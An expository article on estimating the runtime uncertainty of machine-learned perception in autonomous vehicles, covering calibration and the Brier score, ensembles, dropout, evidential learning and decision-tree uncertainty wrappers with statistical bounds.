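# Estimating the uncertainty of machine-learned perception at runtime, and system designs that act on it

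## What perception uncertainty is and how an estimate of it is judged

An autonomous system, such as a self-driving car or a delivery drone, needs a description of its surroundings before it can act: where the lane runs, how far away the next vehicle is, whether the shape at the kerb is a person. Perception is the part of the system that produces this description from cameras, radar and other sensors. Data-driven models, which learn from examples instead of following rules written by an engineer, now do much of this work. A pedestrian detector, for instance, is typically a neural network. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters until its outputs match the pedestrians that people have marked in a large set of images. For a new image, the network then outputs boxes, each with a label and a score.

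These outputs are sometimes wrong. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a fatal crash in which self-driving software classified a pedestrian as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle, with changing predictions of the pedestrian's path. An error can also leave no sign in the output. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) show a simulated drive in bad weather where YOLO, a widely used detector, misses a vehicle. Because the missed vehicle has no box, it has no score that could look suspiciously low.

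### Why the errors remain

Safety engineers usually deal with software errors by specifying what a component must do and then checking that it does it. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) points out that the safety standard for road vehicles assumes such a specification exists, and that perception may not have one. Rules can only partly specify what a pedestrian is. In the paper's example, a detector could discard any "pedestrian" more than nine feet tall. But no list of rules covers everyone who crouches, carries an umbrella or stands half hidden behind a van, which is why engineers turned to learning from examples.

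The examples do not fill the gap, because a training set is always incomplete and the dangerous cases tend to be rare. Salay and colleagues conclude that designers must assume the component will fail from time to time. Testing gives only an estimate of the error rate, and the rate on the road may differ. Kläs and Sembach (2019) state in *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* that engineers can neither prove nor assume that such a component is correct in every situation. Detectors have improved a great deal since then, but Miao and colleagues still describe the boundary between where learned perception works and where it does not as poorly characterised.

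A designer can respond to this in three basic ways. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (Groß, Adler and colleagues, 2022) compares them for two vehicles driving in a platoon. The follower must keep a gap long enough to stop if the leader brakes. How hard the leader can brake depends partly on the friction between its tyres and the road, which the follower does not know exactly.

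The designer can assume the worst case, which here is the highest friction the leader could ever meet. The gap is then long enough in every condition, but longer than necessary on snow, where the leader cannot brake hard. Or the designer can use a learned estimate of friction and allow for its errors with one average figure, fixed during development. The remaining option is for the system to estimate the uncertainty of each output at runtime and widen the gap only when that uncertainty is high.

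Assuming the worst case is simple and hard to dispute, but it only works if the system can still function under that assumption. For a pedestrian detector, the worst case is a person directly in front of the car, and a car that always assumes one never moves. Using an average error rate instead hides differences between conditions. For example, if a detector is wrong in 5% of clear-weather images and 30% of foggy ones, and one image in five is foggy, its average error rate is 10%. That is twice the true rate in clear weather and a third of the true rate in fog, so the average is most misleading where errors are most common. A runtime estimate can capture this difference, but it is harder to justify, because someone must show that the figure for fog is right using only the foggy test images.

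### What the number means

A system that acts on uncertainty needs a precise definition of the term, which is often used loosely. Groß and colleagues define certainty as a lower bound on the probability that an output is correct, justified at a given confidence level by what is currently known. Uncertainty, written u, is the complement of certainty and is therefore an upper bound on the probability of error.

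They also tie u to a failure mode, a specific way of being wrong that matters for safety. In the platoon, the critical failure mode is "friction too low". If the system underestimates the leader's friction, it underestimates how hard the leader can brake and leaves too short a gap. Overestimating the friction only makes the gap longer than necessary. So for an estimated friction of 0.6, u bounds the probability that the true value is above 0.6, and errors in the other direction do not count. A pedestrian detector has different failure modes, such as "person missed" or "person placed too far away", and a single output can have a separate u for each.

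The confidence level describes how strongly the test evidence supports the bound. If a model makes no errors on 1,000 independent test images, its true error probability could still be as high as 0.46%, because a clean run of 1,000 becomes less than 1% likely only above that figure. At a confidence level of 99%, u is therefore 0.46%. Raising the confidence level to 99.99% with the same images doubles u to about 0.92%, although the model has not changed. The score that a neural network shows beside a bounding box differs from this confidence level because the network computes the score itself, and test evidence need not support it.

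Because u is a bound, an uncertainty of 100% means only that nobody knows whether the failure is present, as Groß and colleagues stress. A failure probability of 100% would mean that it definitely is. A model that engineers have never tested in snow gets u = 100% in snow even if it works perfectly there. If its friction estimate were certain to be too low, the system could correct it upwards, but when the uncertainty is 100%, the system can only set the estimate aside.

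### Where uncertainty comes from

Most of the literature distinguishes aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or chance in the data, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. Maram Akila and Joachim Sicking, in the Lamarr Institute's *Uncertainty estimation* (2022), illustrate the epistemic kind with a pedestrian in a carnival lion costume, a case that may be missing from a detector's training data. Their example of the aleatoric kind is a household's electricity use over the next hour, which depends on decisions that can be only partly inferred from past consumption.

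The division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty does not sort real cases well. *Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Khan, Beena and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 186 studies, notes that the same weather counts as aleatoric when it simply varies and as epistemic when engineers have modelled or tested it too little. Estimators do not separate the two cleanly either. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, reviews results in which aleatoric estimators detected unfamiliar inputs about as well as epistemic estimators did, although this is supposed to be an epistemic task. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) attributes the problem to the use of two words for many different concepts.

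*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that epistemic uncertainty cannot be defined as whatever more data would remove, although that definition is common. It constructs a case in which no amount of further data of the usual kind helps, but a single observation of another kind resolves the uncertainty. A comparable case in perception is black ice that looks exactly like wet asphalt. Another million camera images would not tell them apart, but one measurement of wheel slip would. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) takes what seems a sensible view, that uncertainty is reducible only relative to a stated resource, such as more data, another sensor or a richer model.

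A second classification is easier to use in engineering. *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty* (Kläs, 2018) presents a scheme, developed by Kläs and A. M. Vollmer, that arranges three sources of uncertainty like the layers of an onion. The core is model fit, which covers the errors that remain even when the model gets good input of the kind it was designed for. The next layer is input quality, which covers the additional error from darkness, rain, low resolution or a dirty lens. The outermost layer is scope compliance, the risk that the model is being used in a setting it was not meant for. A recogniser tested on German traffic signs is out of scope on an American road. It can also go out of scope within Germany as the signs change, since the country introduced, changed or withdrew more than 40 in 2017 alone.

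This scheme is appealing because each layer points to something an engineer can do. Ordinary testing on clean data measures model fit. Input quality requires tests under known disturbances and a way to recognise those disturbances on the road. That recognition can fail, as it did in the Tesla crashes described in NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), a US regulator's summary of its investigation. For scope, the system can check conditions such as location and date against the limits of what its developers tested. The layers do not correspond to the aleatoric and epistemic kinds of uncertainty, because model fit alone includes both epistemic error, which a better model would remove, and aleatoric error, which no model could.

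A system doesn't need to distinguish these causes when it makes a decision. The designs that Groß and colleagues propose use u regardless of what caused the uncertainty. The causes matter earlier, to whoever has to make sure that the estimator accounts for all of them.

### Judging an estimator

Kläs notes that uncertainty estimates have to be evaluated over a whole set of outputs, by measuring how well they match the errors that occurred. A single output is not enough, because an estimate of u = 5% may be good even if the output turns out to be wrong.

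The most familiar test is calibration. Among all outputs with an estimated uncertainty of 1%, about one in a hundred should be wrong. If more are wrong, the estimator is overconfident, which is the more dangerous error. Calibration is necessary, but a calibrated estimator can still be useless. In the fog example, an estimator that outputs 10% for every image is perfectly calibrated, because the system is wrong on 10% of all images. An estimator that outputs 5% in clear weather and 30% in fog is also perfectly calibrated, but unlike the first, it gives the system a reason to slow down in fog.

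The Brier score registers this difference. Write e = 1 if an output was wrong and e = 0 if it was right. The score is then the average of (u − e)² over all outputs, and lower is better. It is also a proper score, as Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, explains: an estimator cannot improve its expected score by reporting anything other than its best estimate. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the score splits into three parts. In the terms that Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, use for perception,

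Brier score = variance − resolution + unreliability.

The parts come from grouping all outputs with the same u. If q is the share of a group's outputs that are wrong, the average squared difference within the group is q(1 − u)² + (1 − q)u². *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) shows that this equals (u − q)² + q(1 − q). The term (u − q)² is the squared gap between estimated and observed error, and its average over all groups is the unreliability. The average of q(1 − q) is what would remain if calibration were perfect. It equals the variance, which depends only on the model's overall error rate, minus the resolution, which measures how far the groups' error rates spread around that rate.

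In the fog example, the variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, whichever estimator is used. The table adds two badly calibrated estimators to the two good ones.

| Estimator | u in clear weather (true rate 5%) | u in fog (true rate 30%) | Resolution | Unreliability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 10% | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0.0900 |
| Separating | 5% | 30% | 0.0100 | 0 | 0.0800 |
| Overconfident | 1% | 10% | 0.0100 | 0.0093 | 0.0893 |
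| Overcautious | 9% | 50% | 0.0100 | 0.0093 | 0.0893 |

The separating estimator has the best Brier score, as it should. The estimators in the bottom two rows have the same score, although one understates the danger and the other overstates it by the same amount. This is a concern because they can lead the system to act very differently. If the system uses any output whose u is at most 10%, it uses every foggy image with the overconfident estimator, as it would with the constant one, but rejects them all with the overcautious estimator. Too much caution is also a problem. At a limit of 5%, the overcautious estimator causes the system to reject the clear-weather images too, which leaves it with nothing to use.

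Gerber and colleagues therefore report overconfidence separately, as the part of unreliability that comes from understating the error rate. They tested estimators on some 400,000 simulated detections of pedestrians by YOLOv3. One estimator, a decision tree that groups situations by conditions such as distance and weather, had a Brier score of 0.122 against a variance of 0.203. Its resolution was about 0.082, so it accounted for roughly 40% of the variance. Its unreliability was 0.00066, and only about a thousandth of that was overconfidence. For safety, they had deliberately set the tree's estimates as upper bounds at a confidence level of 99.99%, which should be slightly above the observed error rate rather than perfectly calibrated to it.

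The three parts depend on how the evaluator groups the estimates, and Siegert notes that sorting continuous values into bins introduces an error of its own. Without bins, if no two estimates are equal, each group holds one output that is either right or wrong, so every estimator appears to have perfect resolution. All such figures also depend on the test data. An estimator that is well calibrated on German roads in summer may be badly overconfident in a Norwegian winter, and its Brier score from the summer would not reveal this.

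### From estimate to effect

Even a good uncertainty estimate improves safety only if the system acts on it. First, an estimator attaches u to the current output. The system then compares u with a threshold, the acceptable uncertainty, which its designers have to justify from the harm an error could do. If u is too high, the system responds. In the simplest of the four patterns that Groß and colleagues describe, it replaces the uncertain friction value with the worst-case one. Other designs hand control to a simpler function or to a person, or plan a manoeuvre that stays safe across the whole range of plausible values. Finally, the response affects the system as a whole. Assuming worst-case friction widens the gap between vehicles, which lowers the risk of a collision but makes the platoon take up more road. The Brier score measures only the first step, so the overconfident and the overcautious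 estimator can both score 0.0893 even though only one of the two cars drives on into the fog.

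## Estimates produced by the perception model itself

The network is the obvious source of an uncertainty estimate because it already attaches a score to every output. Researchers have tried for about a decade to make these scores trustworthy or to add a better measure. None of their methods yields u directly, because only tests can show whether the network's estimate follows the real error rate.

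### Scores and temperature scaling

The last layer of a classifier outputs one number per class, called a logit and written z, which can have any size. The softmax function turns the K logits into positive scores that add up to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

The softmax function converts logits of 4, 2 and 1 for "pedestrian", "cyclist" and "other" into scores of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Detectors of the YOLO family instead apply the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), to each class separately. With either function, a top score of 0.84 does not necessarily mean a 16% chance of error.

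*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) showed that a network's confidence often does not match its accuracy. A five-layer network had an average confidence close to its accuracy, but a 110-layer network was more accurate and much too confident. The paper attributes this overconfidence to the training loss, −ln p, where p is the network's score for the correct class. Once a large network classifies almost every training image correctly, training can lower the loss further only by pushing these scores towards 1. In one run, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the loss on test images rose.

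Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides every logit by one number T before the softmax. Engineers choose T on held-out images without changing the network. With T = 2, the 0.84 in the example becomes 0.63. Scaling adds almost no computation on a vehicle, and it cannot reduce accuracy because, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes, the ranking of the classes stays the same. With sigmoid scores and a single T, the ranking of the boxes also stays the same, so scaling can improve calibration but cannot help the system tell good boxes from bad ones.

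A softmax score mainly reflects aleatoric uncertainty, such as uncertainty about which of two known classes a blurred shape belongs to. It cannot show that an object belongs to none of the known classes, because the scores must add up to 1 whatever the image shows. Guo and colleagues also assume that the held-out images and the later inputs come from the same distribution. If the temperature T is chosen using images from clear days, the same correction is applied in fog, where it may not fit.

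### A predicted variance

Distances and box edges are quantities, so a plain network outputs a single value for each, without any score. A probabilistic detector adds a second output: for each quantity it gives a mean μ and a variance σ². Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, train such a network with the loss

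L = ln(σ²)/2 + (y − μ)²/(2σ²)

where y is the true value. Suppose the network places a pedestrian 2 metres off. With a variance of 1 the loss is 2.0, with 4 it is 1.19, and with 16 it is 1.51. The loss is lowest when the variance equals the squared error. The network doesn't have the true value at runtime, so what it learns to output is the typical squared error for inputs of that kind.

This is again aleatoric uncertainty, and it varies between objects. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (Ries, Sbeyti and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier results in which the variance correlated with occlusion, distance and poor image quality. Estimating the variance requires a few extra outputs but no extra pass through the network.

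A variance can also be used to estimate the probability of a particular failure mode. If a detector places a person at 20 metres with a standard deviation of 1 metre, the normal distribution gives a 2.3% chance that the person is closer than 18 metres. This figure depends on the variance being correct and on errors following a normal distribution even far from its centre. Ries and colleagues describe raw variances as typically miscalibrated.

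### Averaging over many networks

A score or variance from a single network omits an important source of uncertainty, which is the choice of weights. Many different weights would fit the training data about equally well, and training finds only one set. Networks with these different weights tend to agree on familiar images and may disagree on unfamiliar ones, so their disagreement can serve as a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

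A Bayesian neural network makes this idea exact. It replaces the single set of weights W with a probability distribution over weights given the training data D, and averages the predictions:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, W) p(W | D) dW ≈ (1/N) Σ p(y | x, W_n)

Nobody can compute this distribution exactly for a large network. A common approximation gives every weight a mean and a variance, both adjusted during training. At runtime, the system draws N sets of weights, runs the image through the network with each set and averages the results. Henne, Gansloser and colleagues note in *Machine Learning Methods for Enhanced Reliable Perception of Autonomous Systems* that storing a mean and a variance for each weight doubles the number of parameters. The vehicle also needs enough computing power to run N passes per image.

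Monte Carlo dropout, which Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed in 2016, is an approximation that needs fewer resources. Dropout is a training technique that sets randomly chosen units of the network to zero, and engineers normally turn it off once training ends. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, so each pass uses a different random part of the network, and the spread of the outputs serves as the uncertainty estimate. The method needs no extra parameters, but it still needs N passes, and it doesn't always work on an existing detector without fine-tuning. Müller, Rögelein and Stache (2026), in *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning*, used 5 to 20 passes and had to fine-tune their detectors with the random layers active. After only minimal fine-tuning, the detectors tolerated drop rates of about 1%.

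A deep ensemble estimates uncertainty without Bayesian methods. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues train several networks on the same data, each from a different random start and with the examples in a different order, and average their outputs. They recommend five networks, which require five times the training and storage of one network and five passes for every image. For distances, the combined variance is the average of the variances the networks predict plus the variance of their means, so it includes both noise in the data and disagreement between the networks.

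For classes, a common calculation uses entropy, H = −Σ p_k ln p_k, which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally likely. Suppose five members process the same image:

| Member | Pedestrian | Cyclist | Other | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.394 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.613 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.802 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.898 |
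| 5 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 1.030 |
| Mean of the members | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.747 |

The ensemble averages its members' probabilities, giving 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The entropy of this average is 0.898, out of a maximum of ln 3 = 1.099. The mean entropy of the individual members' outputs is 0.747. The difference, 0.151, measures how much the members disagree.

If all five members had output exactly 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, the entropy of the mean would still be 0.898 but the disagreement would be zero. Many researchers would call this uncertainty aleatoric, meaning that it comes from ambiguity in the image. If all five had given 0.98 to "other", both the entropy and the disagreement would be close to zero, even if the image showed a pedestrian.

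### Evidence in a single pass

Five passes per image are a lot for a vehicle's computer, so researchers have looked for a way to get a similar separation from one. In evidential deep learning, which Sensoy and colleagues introduced in 2018, the network outputs an amount of evidence e_k ≥ 0 for each class instead of a score. Then

α_k = e_k + 1, S = α_1 + … + α_K, p_k = α_k / S

and K/S measures the lack of evidence. With three classes and no evidence at all, S = 3, every class gets a probability of one third, and K/S = 1. Evidence of 5, 2 and 0 gives probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 with K/S = 0.30. Evidence of 59, 29 and 9 gives the same probabilities with K/S = 0.03. So the method separates a balanced judgement based on a lot of evidence from one based on very little, and K/S is meant as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. It is not a probability of error.

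Evidential deep learning requires a new loss function and a new training run. A term in the loss penalises evidence for wrong classes, but the network learns how much evidence to output, and nothing in the method forces that amount to be low for an unfamiliar image. According to *Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection* (2026), Durasov and colleagues found that the standard losses do not carry over to detectors, because background so outnumbers objects that the network becomes underconfident about real objects.

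In *Ev-YOLO*, Barbarit--Gaboriau, Laghmara and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to box edges as well as classes. YOLOv8 already represents the position of each edge as a distribution over 16 bins, so they could treat the bins like classes. For the edges, they had to cap the penalty on wrong evidence at a tenth of its usual weight, because training collapsed at full weight.

### What object detection adds

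A classifier gives one answer per image, while a detector outputs many boxes, each of which can have the wrong class, be in the wrong place, or contain no object. The detector's usual confidence score covers class and existence but doesn't measure how accurately the box's edges are placed.

Sampling methods also have to group the boxes that belong to the same object before averaging them. If five passes each produce twenty boxes, there are a hundred boxes to group. *GroupEnsemble* (Yang, Popović and colleagues, 2026) groups boxes that have the same class and overlap by at least 0.7, where overlap is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The spread of the box edges within a group gives the location uncertainty. The group's score is its highest individual score multiplied by the share of passes that found the object. If two passes out of five find a pedestrian and the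 higher score is 0.9, the group's score is 0.36.

These estimates all require the detector to predict at least one box. Heidecker, El-Khateeb and colleagues (2024), in *Criteria for Uncertainty-based Corner Cases Detection in Instance Segmentation*, used Monte Carlo dropout to sort a detector's outputs into correct, badly placed, misclassified and false detections. They could not do the same for missed objects, "because there is no prediction to work with".

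In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on clear daytime driving images and tested them, without any adaptation, on a second dataset with fog, rain, snow and night scenes. One of them, YOLOv8m, found 54% of the labelled people in clear daylight but only 32% at night. Yet its calibration error, the average gap between score and accuracy across all boxes, fell from 0.020 in daylight to 0.014 at night, and the share of its "person" boxes that were correct rose from 74% to 78%. Both measures cover only the boxes the detector produced, so they would suggest that it worked slightly better at night even though it missed more of the people.

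The two datasets differ in more than lighting, so darkness may not explain the whole drop. Whatever the cause, box calibration is averaged only over predicted boxes, so it does not account for people the model misses.

An ensemble helps if at least one member finds the object and the system keeps that member's box. Yang and colleagues keep a box that only one member found, but give it a low scaled score. *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) deletes groups that contain a single box. This removes false alarms, but it also removes the only evidence of a pedestrian whom five of six members missed. When every member misses a person, there is no box for that person, so an estimate that someone was missed has to apply to something else, such as a region of the image or the driving conditions.

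### Comparisons in fog, bad weather and new cities

Yang and colleagues compared a plain detector, a detector using Monte Carlo dropout, and a five-member ensemble. They tested them on German street scenes and on similar scenes with simulated fog that limits visibility to 150 metres. Their quality measure rewards both accurate boxes and realistic uncertainty about them. Mean average precision (mAP) is the usual measure of detection accuracy.

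| | Plain detector | Monte Carlo dropout | Ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, clear / fog (higher is better) | 9.4 / 9.5 | 18.9 / 17.7 | 19.3 / 17.5 |
| Calibration error in %, clear / fog | 11.8 / 17.1 | 10.9 / 14.6 | 9.8 / 12.1 |
| mAP, clear / fog | 37.8 / 26.1 | 38.5 / 26.4 | 38.8 / 26.4 |
| Time in the decoder | 10.7 ms | 18.4 ms | 53.4 ms |

The jump in quality from about 9 to about 19 overstates the improvement, because the plain detector loses points simply for reporting no location uncertainty. The calibration figures are more informative. Fog raised the plain detector's error by 5.3 points and the ensemble's by only 2.3. Dropout was fast because its five passes ran in parallel, and the reported times cover only the decoder, the later part of the network. The ensemble members also shared one encoder, the part that processes the raw image, so five fully separate networks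 would have added many more parameters than the reported 107%.

Beemelmanns and colleagues got the opposite result when they tested a camera-based and a lidar-based three-dimensional detector on nuScenes, a large driving dataset. For the camera-based detector, intervals for box position missed their stated coverage by an average of 4.4 percentage points when computed from a predicted variance, 28.9 points with a six-member ensemble, and 35.9 points with Monte Carlo dropout. The ensemble also reduced mean average precision (mAP) from 38.3 to 33.2.

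The paper attributes this result to the grouping step, which merged small objects that stand close together, such as traffic cones and barriers. A second reason may be that the ensemble's variance, as described, comes only from the spread of the boxes, whereas the original method adds the variance that each member predicts. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had already shown that spread alone is the weaker estimate. The result is therefore evidence against a common way of building ensembles for detection more than against ensembles in general. It is also a good reason to use the predicted variance on a vehicle with little computing power, since it takes almost no extra computation.

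In the same experiments, temperature scaling reduced calibration error less when conditions changed. With a separate T for each class, it cut the camera detector's error from 8.6% to 5.3% on ordinary data. The same values of T cut it from 13.0% to 10.3% on artificially corrupted images. For a detector trained and calibrated in Boston and tested in Singapore, the error fell from 10.1% to 8.5%, about the same as the uncorrected detector's error on ordinary data. Making the correction depend on how familiar the input looks, an idea taken from detectors of unfamiliar inputs, lowered the error slightly further, to 9.7% on the corrupted images and 8.0% in Singapore. On ordinary data it did slightly worse than the plain correction, at 5.8%.

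Predicted variances were still somewhat useful under such a shift. Ries and colleagues used them to set margins around the detector's boxes, calibrating the margins on held-out data with a conformal method. They trained the detector on one driving dataset and tested it on another, CODA. Replacing fixed-width margins with variance-based ones raised the overlap with the true boxes from 45% to 51%, but lowered the share of true boxes that the expanded boxes contained from 72% to 70%.

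Barbarit--Gaboriau and colleagues studied a much harsher shift. They trained on KITTI, a German driving dataset, and tested on MUSES, which contains adverse weather. The evidential detector's mAP fell from 86.3 to 6.7, and ordinary YOLOv8 did no better. Yet the evidential detector's uncertainty still separated wrong boxes from correct ones. A randomly chosen wrong box had higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one 95% of the time, compared with 93% on KITTI.

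Entropy calculated from the same detector's outputs separated the boxes even better than K/S, at 98%. K/S therefore added nothing here, and the benefit must come from how the evidential loss trains the network. Separation also improved for ordinary YOLOv8, from 79% to 83%, which suggests that part of the improvement arises because errors on MUSES are easier to recognise. With an mAP of 6.7, a system that discards every doubtful box would have very few detections left to use for driving.

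The two YOLO studies found different results for calibration under shift. Mahin and colleagues found that the smallest YOLOv8 model stayed well calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.016 in clear weather and 0.014 at night. Barbarit--Gaboriau and colleagues found that the same model's calibration error rose from 0.034 to 0.154 on MUSES. The severity of the shift is a likely reason for the difference, since accuracy fell by 58% in the first study and 93% in the second. Good calibration in one kind of bad weather is therefore weak evidence of good calibration in another.

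### Wrong and confident for the same reason

The main objection to all these methods is that the same network produces both the output and the uncertainty estimate. If a pedestrian in dark clothes on an unlit road produces nearly the same internal signals as an empty road, the detector misses the pedestrian, and those signals provide no basis for a high uncertainty estimate.

Ensembles answer this objection best, because their members are different networks. *Shifts* (2021), which introduces datasets for testing models under changed conditions, argues that each member may rely on a misleading pattern in the data, but the members rely on different ones, so the effects partly cancel. This is plausible for accidents of training, but less so for gaps in the data, which all members share. *Asymmetric Duos* (2025) adds that members fine-tuned from one pretrained network tend to end up too similar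 to give much benefit, and engineers now build many detectors by fine-tuning a pretrained network.

Misses shared by all members can greatly raise an ensemble's miss rate. Suppose each of five members misses 10% of pedestrians. If the misses were independent, all five would miss the same person in 0.001% of cases. Now suppose 2% of pedestrians are invisible to every member and the other misses are independent. Each member can still have a 10% miss rate, but the ensemble misses about 2% of pedestrians, 2,000 times as many. Adding members does not reduce that 2%. Because the members agree perfectly on these pedestrians, only tests on them would reveal the problem.

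Experiments support both sides in part. *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020) cites a 2019 comparison by Ovadia and colleagues as showing that ensembles were a very strong baseline for calibration under shift. The fog results of Yang and colleagues also favor ensembles. But *Robustness via Cross-Domain Ensembles* (2021) applied distortions absent from the networks' training data and found that the ensemble's uncertainty rose with the error at first, then stopped rising while the error kept growing. In *A Kernel Framework to Quantify a Model's Local Predictive Uncertainty* (2021), which tested small networks on simple tasks, the correlation between a ten-member ensemble's uncertainty and its actual errors was 0.39 for handwritten digits with altered brightness, but only 0.13 for rotated photographs of objects.

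Uncertainty estimates from newer detectors have a similar limit. Müller and colleagues tested Monte Carlo dropout and two related methods on three detectors, using images increasingly unlike the training data, from bad weather to cartoons and tattoos. Accuracy fell sharply, while entropy rose consistently but only slightly. If engineers set an entropy threshold using ordinary images, it would therefore miss many of the new errors.

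The fog experiment shows that an ensemble only partly answers the objection. The ensemble more than halved the damage that fog did to calibration, so the scores of the remaining boxes better matched how often those boxes were correct. But its mAP in fog was 26.4, compared with 26.1 for the single detector. Objects that fog hid from one member were mostly hidden from the others too.

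## Uncertainty wrappers, which estimate from outside the model

An uncertainty wrapper is a separate component that reads observable conditions, such as rain, darkness or distance, and looks up how often the model was wrong under those conditions in tests. If fog hides a pedestrian from every network in an ensemble, none of the networks gives a warning. A wrapper can still report high uncertainty if the car has a fog sensor and tests have shown that the detector misses many people in fog. The wrapper treats the model as a black box, so engineers can add one to a detector that they cannot open or retrain.

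Kläs and Sembach introduced the design using traffic sign recognition as their example, and in 2020 Kläs and Lisa Jöckel developed it into a general procedure for building wrappers. In *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning*, Kläs gives as a reason for estimating from outside the model that training tends to make a model ignore information that doesn't help with its task, even if an uncertainty estimate needs it. For example, knowing that it is raining hard helps predict whether a sign recogniser will err, but doesn't help identify the sign.

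### Building and running a wrapper

Gerber and colleagues built a wrapper for a pedestrian detector. Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain*, built several for models that classify blood cells. Both teams followed essentially the same steps:

1. Engineers define the failure mode, such as "pedestrian missed", and the scope, such as passenger cars in German cities. They choose the quality factors, which are conditions they expect to affect errors, and a way to measure each one.
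2. They run the model on labelled training data. For each case they record the factor readings and whether the model erred.
3. They train a decision tree to predict the errors from the readings. The algorithm finds the factor and cut-off that best separate wrong outputs from right ones, for example "distance above 15 metres", and then splits each of the two groups in the same way. The final groups are the leaves of the tree.
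4. They sort a second labelled data set, the calibration data, into the leaves. If a leaf receives too few cases, they prune it, which merges it with its neighbour.
5. In each remaining leaf they count the cases n and the errors k, and calculate an upper bound u_leaf on the error probability.
6. On the road, the wrapper reads the factors, finds the matching leaf and outputs its bound, raised to allow for the chance that the vehicle is out of scope.

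The second data set is needed because the algorithm chose the splits to fit the errors in the first, so counts from the first would be biased. The two sets can also have different mixes of conditions. Gerber and colleagues trained their tree on 1.2 million simulated cases in which all kinds of weather were equally common, so that it could learn from rare weather. For calibration they used 402,040 cases with weather drawn from ten years of German observations.

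For step 5, let CL be the confidence level. The bound is the value of u_leaf that solves

Σ C(n, i) · u_leaf^i · (1 − u_leaf)^(n−i) = 1 − CL, summed over i = 0, 1, …, k

The left side is the probability of seeing k or fewer errors in n cases if the true error probability is u_leaf. If the true error probability were higher, the probability of seeing k or fewer errors would be less than 1 − CL. u_leaf is the one-sided bound that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. Scholz (2007) calls it exact because it covers the true error probability at least a fraction CL of the time, whatever that probability is.

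Step 6 needs the probability p_out that the current input is outside the scope. Nobody can test a model on a representative sample of everything outside its scope, so Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, assume that it always fails there. This gives

u = u_leaf · (1 − p_out) + p_out = 1 − (1 − u_leaf)(1 − p_out)

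Kläs and Jöckel, in *Managing Uncertainty for Data-Driven Components*, illustrate the result with a German traffic sign recogniser. At a confidence level of 99.99%, the wrapper puts the uncertainty below 0.2% in dry weather in Germany and below 1.7% in rain of 7 millimetres per hour. When the GPS coordinates are in New York, it cannot give a bound below 100%.

The scope term, p_out, has a weaker basis than the leaf term. A GPS check can rule out that the system is in New York, but it cannot detect a change in the design of a German sign. Kläs and colleagues write that p_out usually cannot be estimated from statistics alone, and they rely partly on pessimistic expert estimates. In their example p_out is 0.05%, which is small beside a leaf bound of 1.7% but 50 times larger than a target of 10⁻⁵. With such a target, the expert estimate would matter more than the test data. *Scope Compliance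 Uncertainty Estimate* (Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues, 2023) proposes using a continuous measure of how far recent inputs differ from the training data as an input to this term.

### How many cases a bound needs

If a leaf contains no errors, the formula for the bound reduces to

u_leaf = 1 − (1 − CL)^(1/n)

For 200 error-free cases at 99.9% confidence, this gives an upper bound on the error rate of 1 − 0.001^(1/200), or about 3.4%. The true error rate may be much lower, but 200 cases are too few to establish that. The next table gives the bound for other counts at the same confidence level.

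| Cases in the leaf | Errors | Observed error rate | u_leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 0% | 3.4% |
| 200 | 1 | 0.5% | 4.5% |
| 200 | 10 | 5% | 11.6% |
| 2,000 | 100 | 5% | 6.7% |
| 20,000 | 1,000 | 5% | 5.5% |

The last three rows show why step 4 prunes the tree. Suppose a single leaf holds 20,000 cases with an error rate of 5%. Dividing it into a hundred leaves with the same error rate reveals nothing about the model but raises the bound from 5.5% to 11.6%. A split is worthwhile only if it separates groups whose error rates differ by more than the precision lost. Jöckel and colleagues pruned leaves with fewer than 200 calibration cases for one cell type and fewer than 50 for the others. At their confidence level of 99%, even an error-free leaf of the minimum size would have a bound of 2.3% or 8.8%, respectively.

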